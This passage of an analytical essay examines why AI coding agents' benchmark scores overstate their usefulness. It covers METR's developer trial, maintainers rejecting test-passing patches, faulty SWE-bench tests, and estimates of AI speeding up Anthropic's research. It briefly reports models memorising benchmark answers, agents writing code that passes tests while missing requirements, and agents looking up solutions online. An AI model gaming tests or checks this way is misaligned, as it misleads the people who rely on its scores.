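The scores are too close together to support the blog's conclusion that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. Their square roots give typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so assuming no change improves the predictions by little more than one point. With only five models, this kind of test also tends to favour the simplest description, because a line fitted to four points can miss the fifth badly. The last four models came out between February and September 2025, so they could show at most seven months without progress.

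A yes-or-no decision can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were code that passed the tests and fell short only on style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared as *Are LLMs not getting better?* (2026), objected that METR had mixed top models with cheaper ones and had tested nothing after Sonnet 4.5, although many programmers noticed a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges reports of a jump but points out that people made similar claims throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured the newer models' merge rates as carefully.

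### How realistic the review was

The agents had one attempt at each issue, while human contributors usually get comments and try again. Golden patches are the result of that process, so METR compared the agents' first drafts with people's final versions. METR acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The comparison is still a fair test of what the benchmark score means, because the benchmark also gives agents a single attempt and counts the issue as resolved if the patch passes the tests.

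The issues were also old, and the maintainers saw each patch in a copy of the project from that time. They may have recognised golden patches, since that code was already in their project, which would have raised the 68% and made the agents look worse by comparison. If standards had become stricter since the original merge, the 68% would instead be too low for code that was acceptable when it was merged. The adjustment corrects for this only if stricter standards affect AI patches to the same degree.

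Projects normally run tests and style checks automatically on every pull request. METR couldn't do this with old versions of the code, so it instead told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. An agent that could see the results of such checks might have corrected some of its style errors before anyone read the code. But METR's instruction to ignore missing tests helped the agents, and probably mattered more. In the August study, 14 of the 15 submissions had too few tests.

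Several models had attempted each issue, so the maintainers saw the same problem repeatedly. METR found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient over time.

Four reviewers are a weak basis for a general standard. The gap was more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter. Standards may also change as agents write and review more code. If agents do most of the maintenance, duplicated functions and thin documentation might matter less than they do now. METR raised this possibility in its August study but thought it somewhat unlikely, since good documentation and avoiding duplication generally become more useful as a project grows.

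### Tests that reject correct code

The benchmark's tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the issues, even though OpenAI had screened the benchmark for such faults in 2024.

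In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One issue requested that pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the issue doesn't mention that name, so a solution that names the function anything else fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the issue didn't describe. One set of tests from the mathematics package SymPy covers three bugs, but the agent receives a description of only one.

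The 59.4% applies to issues chosen because a strong model struggled with them. That is about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark. If the remaining issues were all sound, a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. When maintainers checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, they considered the code good enough on only one of the 27 issues. The patches weren't a random sample, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost a fifth. The two results also concern different failures. Weaker models fail mostly because their code is wrong, whereas a model that solves 80% of the issues fails about 100, and many of those may be among the 82 with faulty tests. METR's assumption that code failing the tests wouldn't be merged is therefore reasonable for the models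 it studied but would be much less safe for later ones.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark's tasks. Each could reproduce the golden patch or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software.

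OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming. Its evidence shows that memorization contributes to the scores, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in retiring it, since leaked answers can make rivals look better. Leaked answers could also distort merge rates, because a model that has memorized the golden patch would produce code that maintainers had already accepted.

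OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' scores on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Many of these have tests that are too strict, which can understate a model's ability. Some have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass and scores can overstate ability. Engineers judged insufficient testing to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

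### Newer models

Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, tested whether code improves in other ways as models learn to pass more tests. They compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3.2, on 300 issues from an easier version of SWE-bench. The later models solved more issues (133 against 108 for Claude, and 133 against 79 for DeepSeek). They then compared patches only on issues that both models in a pair had solved, because a model that solves harder issues might otherwise seem to write worse code. Two programs that search code for security and maintenance problems found no significant difference between the earlier and later models. Processing time hardly differed either, and the later models' code used slightly more memory.

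This is weak evidence that mergeability has stopped improving. One of the programs found no difference between the two models' patches on most issues, which suggests it wasn't sensitive enough to detect small ones. Neither program can check whether a patch duplicates an existing function or fits a project's design, as a maintainer would.

The benchmark FrontierCode is meant to measure directly whether maintainers would merge a solution. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it misses any requirement classed as a blocker. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other requirements it meets. Tests check some requirements and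 language models check others, so maintainers don't read the individual solutions.

In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same message either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that code with this flaw could not be merged.

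Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, with a score of 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. From these one can work out the scores on the easier tasks:

- easiest 50: (150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) ÷ 50 ≈ 87%
- middle 50: (100 × 34.3 − 50 × 13.4) ÷ 50 ≈ 55%

These numbers are approximate, because Cognition reports each score at the model's best-performing setting. They still show that a single figure for mergeability means little unless you know the tasks. The share of solutions that would be merged must be at least as high as the score, since a solution with no blockers can still lose points for minor faults.

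Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents, and outsiders can't easily check its results because it keeps the tasks private to stop them from leaking into training data. It has also revised the benchmark since June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a score of zero to agents that look up the solution online, and Cognition's public results now use version 2.0.

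### Merge rates on GitHub

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 GitHub pull requests from five agents and found that projects had merged 71.5%, closed 21.6% without merging and left the rest open. That merge rate is far above the 39% of test-passing patches that METR's maintainers accepted.

The GitHub figure has a different denominator because it counts only the code that people submit. Suppose a developer has an agent attempt ten issues, discards six poor results and submits the other four, and the project merges three. The merge rate is 75%, but the agent has produced mergeable code for only 30% of the issues. People also choose which work to give an agent, and they can correct its code before or after submitting it.

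Some of the merged code may have had little or no review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time to a decision on a pull request was under an hour. Many of these pull requests may come from people working on their own projects, who can merge code without anyone else's approval.

The average also depends heavily on Codex. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which covers the same number of pull requests, counts 21,799 from Codex. Projects merged 82.6% of those, compared with about 51% for the other four agents combined. GitHub Copilot had the lowest rate, at 43.0%, and Devin had 53.8%. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers only bug fixes, Codex's merge rate was again nearly twice Copilot's, but over a fifth of Copilot's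 pull requests were still open.

Such differences in merge rate don't rank the agents by quality. An agent that opens a pull request as soon as it starts work will have a lower merge rate than one whose user checks the code before a pull request is opened, even if both write the same code. Merge rates also depend on the choice of projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first, with an estimated merge rate of 84.3%, and Codex second, with 73.5%, but Claude's figure comes from 50 repositories and Codex's from 274.

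How often projects merge agents' changes depends heavily on the type of work. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their attempts to make software faster. The bug-fix rate is the most relevant to SWE-bench Verified, which consists of issues that need changes to working code.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 78.9% for human pull requests, based on 199,343 changes to files that set up servers and networks. This work is too specialized for the rate to serve as a baseline for agents' code in general. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies found lower merge rates for agents than for people. In their own analysis of 40,214 pull requests, characteristics of the person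 or agent submitting the code were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged it. A low merge rate may therefore partly reflect who is using an agent.

Individual decisions by maintainers can also be hard to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster and found that 61% of rejections gave no reason. Reviewers asked for a speed measurement in only 3% of cases. In a pilot, the researchers reran some of the rejected changes. A quarter delivered the improvement the agent had claimed and more than half did not, although most of those failures appeared in test conditions another agent had devised.

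## Whether the slowdown and the benchmark gains contradict each other

In early 2025, agents could pass the tests for many real software issues, yet experienced developers took longer when they could use the same models. These results seem to contradict each other, but only with the help of an argument like this one:

1. Benchmark success shows that an agent can do developers' tasks.
2. An agent that can do a task should save its user time on that task.
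3. METR's trial validly measured how long developers took with and without AI.

The first two premises imply that AI will save developers time. In METR's trial it didn't, so one of the premises must be false unless the benchmarks and the trial concern different kinds of work. Chance doesn't easily explain the conflict. The trial's confidence interval almost reaches zero, but an effect of zero would also contradict the prediction, and the data are hard to reconcile with large savings.

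### What passing the tests shows

The case against the first premise is that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. METR made this argument in August 2025, a month after publishing the trial, pointing out that benchmarks contain tasks a program can score, while people often give AI other kinds of work. METR suggested that this difference explains part of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon and the slowdown. METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and OpenAI found that models had seen some of the benchmark's answers in training. Both findings support the view that benchmarks overstate what agents can do.

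But METR's time-horizon scale predicted fairly well how often an agent would write working code in the trial's own projects. In the August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% of issues, which had taken people 78 minutes on average. The model's 50% horizon was 60 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, β in the time-horizon formula is about 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, and the predicted success rate on a 78-minute task is

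p = σ(0.6 × (log₂ 60 − log₂ 78)) ≈ 0.44.

That is well within METR's confidence interval of 19% to 57%. The agent arguably did better than the scale predicts, because the scale is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the work. If a newcomer would have needed five times as long as the projects' own developers, the formula predicts a success rate of only 17%.

The comparison is rough because METR chose issues that came with tests, and these may be more clearly specified than most. It also used a basic agent without specialised tools, which probably lowered the success rate. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the slowdown to agents being able to write working code only on benchmarks.

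The first premise is therefore partly true if "doing a task" means writing code that works, but mostly false if it means finishing the job to a maintainer's standard. The benchmarks support the premise only in the first sense. The argument depends on the second, because developers in the trial had to finish the job to that standard.

### Whether the trial missed a benefit

People who reject the third premise often argue that the developers hadn't learned to use Cursor, although METR found little sign of this in the first few dozen hours of use. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, raises the related possibility that Cursor itself didn't get as much out of the models as METR gets out of the same models in benchmarks. METR uses a lot of effort and many tokens to get a model to perform well in a benchmark.

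Becker helped run the trial and at first found its results hard to believe. In *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, he told McKenzie that the team watched many hours of recordings to check whether something had gone wrong. He saw no way the developers could have used the agents enormously better, though he acknowledged that there might be strategies he didn't know about. He also saw nothing to persuade him that being paid by the hour had made people slow down.

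If Cursor did limit the models' performance, the third premise would still be true, because the trial measured how long people took with the tools they had, and the screen recordings broadly confirmed their reported times. The second premise would be in doubt, because a model that can do a task in a carefully built setup might not save time in an ordinary code editor.

### Different tasks and different people

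The slowdown and the benchmark gains could both be right because they concern different work. Becker told McKenzie that the trial's setting was "extremely weird", and he thinks the developers' long experience and their large, old projects were important causes of the slowdown. The tasks behind the time-horizon scale are self-contained and well specified. METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

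The human times on the time-horizon scale also come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers when METR timed both on its own code. If that ratio held for the trial's issues, which took maintainers about 100 minutes without AI, a newcomer would need 8 to 30 hours for each. A model with a one-hour horizon would rarely complete such an issue alone, so the slowdown would not contradict the benchmark gains.

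This explanation goes too far, because the agent passed the tests on more than a third of the issues in the August study. Familiarity probably matters mainly because it makes an issue quick to do by hand. Suppose a maintainer needs 93 minutes to do an issue with an agent and 78 minutes to do it alone. Using the agent then takes the maintainer 15 minutes longer. A newcomer who would need 390 minutes alone would save time with the agent even if she took three times as long with it as the maintainer does, or 279 minutes.

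The difference in people therefore resolves only part of the conflict. A maintainer who can do the work in 78 minutes should still save some time with an agent that does it in less, unless using the agent takes a lot of time.

### How long a developer can afford to spend on an agent

The second premise leaves out the work of using an agent. A developer has to write a prompt, wait, read the result and then repair it:

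time with an agent = overhead (prompting, waiting and reading) + repair.

METR's August study estimates that an issue takes roughly 78 minutes to do by hand, and that the agent's code takes roughly 42 minutes to repair, or 26 if it passed the tests. It gives no figure for the overhead, but the overhead needed to produce any particular result is the total time that result implies minus the repair time.

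| Result for the developer | Total time | Overhead, all submissions | Overhead, submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 62 minutes | 20 minutes | 36 minutes |
| No change | 78 minutes | 36 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 19% more time | 93 minutes | 51 minutes | 67 minutes |

Unmergeable code alone therefore doesn't explain the slowdown. On METR's figures, a developer could hand the whole issue to the agent, spend 20 minutes prompting, waiting and reading, fix everything that was wrong, and still save about a fifth of her time. To be 19% slower, she would have to spend 51 minutes prompting, waiting and reading, about two-thirds of the time the job takes by hand.

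In the trial's recordings, waiting, reviewing and cleaning up together took about 13% of the time with AI allowed, or 12 minutes on a 93-minute issue. Repeated attempts could take 51 minutes if a developer went through three 17-minute rounds of prompting, waiting and reading, and the developers did reject most of the AI's suggestions. But the recordings don't show that much overhead on a typical issue.

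The calculation assumes that an agent works alone on the whole issue. Most participants instead worked interactively, asking for smaller pieces of code, changing them and writing some of the code themselves. The two ways of working would involve different amounts of waiting and repairing code, so these figures can't be used to break down the trial's 19% slowdown.

The repair times are also doubtful, because METR's staff guessed them while able to see the human solution. Developers in the trial had no finished solution to compare with and would have had to find what was wrong before fixing it. With 20 minutes of overhead, a 19% slowdown would require 73 minutes of repair, 1.7 times METR's estimate. A rough guess could quite possibly be off by that much. But maintainers know their project's rules and might make some repairs faster than METR's staff expected. METR also took the issues from the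 trial without stating whether their developers had used AI, so the 78 minutes may include AI-assisted work.

The same figures show why a large gain on a benchmark can produce a modest saving. Of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed, 4 had passed the tests. Repair times for the other 11 must have averaged

(15 × 42 − 4 × 26) ÷ 11 ≈ 48 minutes.

If all 15 had passed and needed the same 26 minutes, the test score would have risen from 27% to 100%, but the average repair time would have fallen by only 16 minutes. For a developer with 51 minutes of overhead, the total would have fallen from 93 minutes to 77, turning a 19% slowdown into a 1% saving. Even a perfect score would therefore hardly help this developer if the quality of passing code and the overhead stayed the same. In practice, a better model would probably also need fewer attempts and write better documentation, so the saving would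 be larger.

### Checking the agent's work

Much of the overhead comes from not knowing whether the code is right. Becker suggests that an agent might have to be correct 95 to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking. He offers this as a possible explanation and hasn't measured the threshold, but a simple calculation can give figures in that range.

Suppose a check takes c minutes and catches every fault, and a fault that slips through costs L extra minutes later. If the agent is right with probability p, skipping the check saves time only if

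(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c ÷ L.

If a check takes 30 minutes and a missed fault causes 10 hours of extra work, skipping the check saves time on average only if the agent is right more than 95% of the time. The threshold rises to 99% if a missed fault causes 50 hours of work, perhaps because thousands of other programs use the project, and falls to 50% for a throwaway script where a missed fault causes one hour of work. This may be one reason why people who write small new programs report much larger time savings than maintainers of old ones.

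A long 50% time horizon provides little information about such thresholds. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Extending the same curve gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes, but this is only an illustration because the data can't support an estimate that far along the curve. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones.

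Handing work to an agent can also slow down the work that follows. Becker describes a job with two parts, A and B, where the AI is quicker at A but can't do B, and B requires knowing how A was done. Suppose each part takes 60 minutes by hand. The AI reduces A to 20 minutes, but the developer then needs 110 minutes for B because she has to work out what the AI did. The job takes 130 minutes instead of 120, even though A went three times as fast.

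Becker believes that this contributes to the gap between benchmarks and real work, but it can explain the trial's slowdown only when both parts belong to the same issue. METR timed each issue separately and randomly chose which ones allowed AI. If using AI on one issue made the next one harder, the lost time would fall on issues that didn't allow AI about as often as on those that did, so the measured slowdown would tend not to include it.

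The second of the three premises is the weakest. An agent that can write working code saves time only if prompting it and then checking and repairing its code take less time than doing the job by hand, and maintainers can do that quickly on projects they know well. The trial and the benchmarks can therefore both be right. Exactly how the developers lost time remains unclear, because METR's recordings and repair estimates together don't fully explain it.

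### Benchmark progress since the trial

The models in the trial are now far behind the best ones. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is at least four doublings in little more than a year. The exact figure means little, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR had added no newer model by August 2026.

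SWE-bench Verified has also become less useful for measuring the leading models. These models resolved 40 to 52% of its issues in early 2025 and, according to METR, around 70 to 75% by that August. Even then, METR thought it unlikely that agents could fully resolve 75% of real pull requests. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a measure of progress.

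Neither benchmark can therefore precisely measure how much better the best models of late 2026 are. Becker told McKenzie that this problem was another reason to run trials. Benchmarks go from too hard to too easy faster and faster, whereas a trial can still distinguish people who work 1.2 times as fast from people who work twice as fast. But many people wouldn't take part in METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI.

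### A constant gap or slower growth

Benchmarks can overstate the length of tasks that agents do usefully and still show how fast agents are improving. Suppose an agent's time horizon for usable code, which a developer can merge with little extra work, is one-eighth of its time horizon for code that passes tests. The usable horizon is then three doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the usable horizon reaches any given length a year after the test-passing horizon does.

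METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons have doubled since 2023 depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. The estimate is 131 days with the newer set of tasks and 165 days with the older set, so three doublings would take about 13 or 16 months. The estimates differ because changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

A slower rate of improvement in usable work would matter far more. In the table, the test-passing horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The usable horizon starts at one-eighth of that and doubles every four months in one case and every eight months in the other.

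| Time from the start | Test-passing horizon | Usable horizon, doubling every 4 months | Usable horizon, doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 1 hour | 21 minutes |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 2.8 hours |

If both grow at the same rate, usable work stays one year behind the benchmark. If usable work grows at the slower rate, it falls another six months behind every year, and after three years the benchmark horizon is about 180 times as long as the usable one. Extrapolating from the benchmark would then greatly overstate what agents could do for a software project.

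Performance on real work could plausibly grow more slowly than benchmark scores, because companies train models partly on tasks that a program can score. METR warned that improving at such tasks may not bring a corresponding gain in real work. Rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't directly reward it for reusing an existing function or explaining its code. But language models can also judge documentation and design, and companies could use those judgments in training. METR's agent made decent but incomplete progress on these parts of the work, and METR thought they might improve about as fast as the ability to write working code while remaining behind it.

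The limited evidence mildly favours a constant gap. In the study where maintainers reviewed patches, it is uncertain whether merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, and the share of passing patches that maintainers would merge didn't fall. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a METR study of other fields, which found generally similar rates of improvement on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving. The horizons themselves differed greatly between fields. This fits a common trend with different starting points, but these are all benchmarks, so they can't show whether mergeable code follows the same trend.

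METR's estimates of completion time also moved in the expected direction, from 19% longer with AI in early 2025 to slightly shorter in the second trial. That change is hard to measure because some tasks and developers are missing. The newest models in the merge-rate study are from September 2025, so it would not show a gap that has widened since then.

If test-passing horizons are still eight times as long as usable ones, an agent with a test-passing horizon of 16 hours has a usable horizon of two hours. Two hours is how long the work would take someone new to the project, and a maintainer might need only a fraction of that. An agent can therefore have a long benchmark horizon and save maintainers only a modest amount of time, even if progress has not slowed.

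### Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

METR ran the trial to learn how AI affects AI research, but its result is a poor guide to the size of that effect because most work in an AI company differs from maintaining an old open-source library. Becker believes AI helped his own work on smaller projects where he had less expertise.

The trial does provide good evidence against measuring the effect by asking researchers how much faster AI makes them. Becker told McKenzie that people shouldn't put much faith in such answers, though he wouldn't claim on the basis of 16 developers that they are always too high. In a later review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording and its own earlier finding that people have difficulty answering such questions accurately.

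The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff estimated a 12-fold productivity gain in October 2026, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain isn't the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

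Even an accurate answer about coding would overstate the effect on research if other work limits the pace. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it k times as fast. If the amount of other work per project stays the same, the researcher completes projects faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ k).

This gives 1.5 when k is 3 and 1.85 when k is 12, and never exceeds 2. The same limit applies to code output in the discussion of Kwa's argument about Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. If coding used to take half the time and every project still needed as much other work as before, code output couldn't more than double. An eightfold rise therefore means researchers now write more code for the same amount of other work, for instance by testing more ideas. How much that helps depends on whether the additional ideas are as good as the old ones.

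Measuring how fast a company's models improve avoids some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to thezvi, the report Anthropic published that month with Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. In November, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range includes Anthropic's September finding.

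METR also had newer data, and its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with another model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae attributes the difference to METR's inclusion of models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly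 how much.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the recent pace of benchmark gains is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

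METR's figure compares two growth rates, so it would still be right if agents' usable work had always lagged their benchmark scores by the same factor. But the index of scores covers tasks that are easy to check. If Anthropic's models have recently improved faster on those tasks than on the rest of research, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

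METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and isn't confident in that conclusion.

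Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Before the 2025 trial, experts expected AI to cut developers' time by nearly 40%, but it rose. In 2026, according to thezvi, METR's team didn't expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. So the slowdown of early 2025 was a poor basis for predicting a small effect on AI research a year and a half later.

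METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

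Nobody had to give up AI for this pilot, so it avoids the main cause of refusals in METR's second trial. It also measures how quickly people reach a fixed result, not how productive they feel. But the task is like a benchmark task in that the goal is clear, a program can measure the running time, and no maintainer has to accept the code. The gain from a newer model could be smaller on research where people disagree about what to try or whether it worked.

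The 1.8 speed factor compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.84 from the 2025 trial, which compares working with AI to working without it. If people doing this task were 1.2 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, they would be about 2.2 times as fast with Fable 5 (1.2 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without AI, they would be about 1.5 times as fast with Fable 5. METR could find out which estimate is closer by giving a third group the same task without AI.
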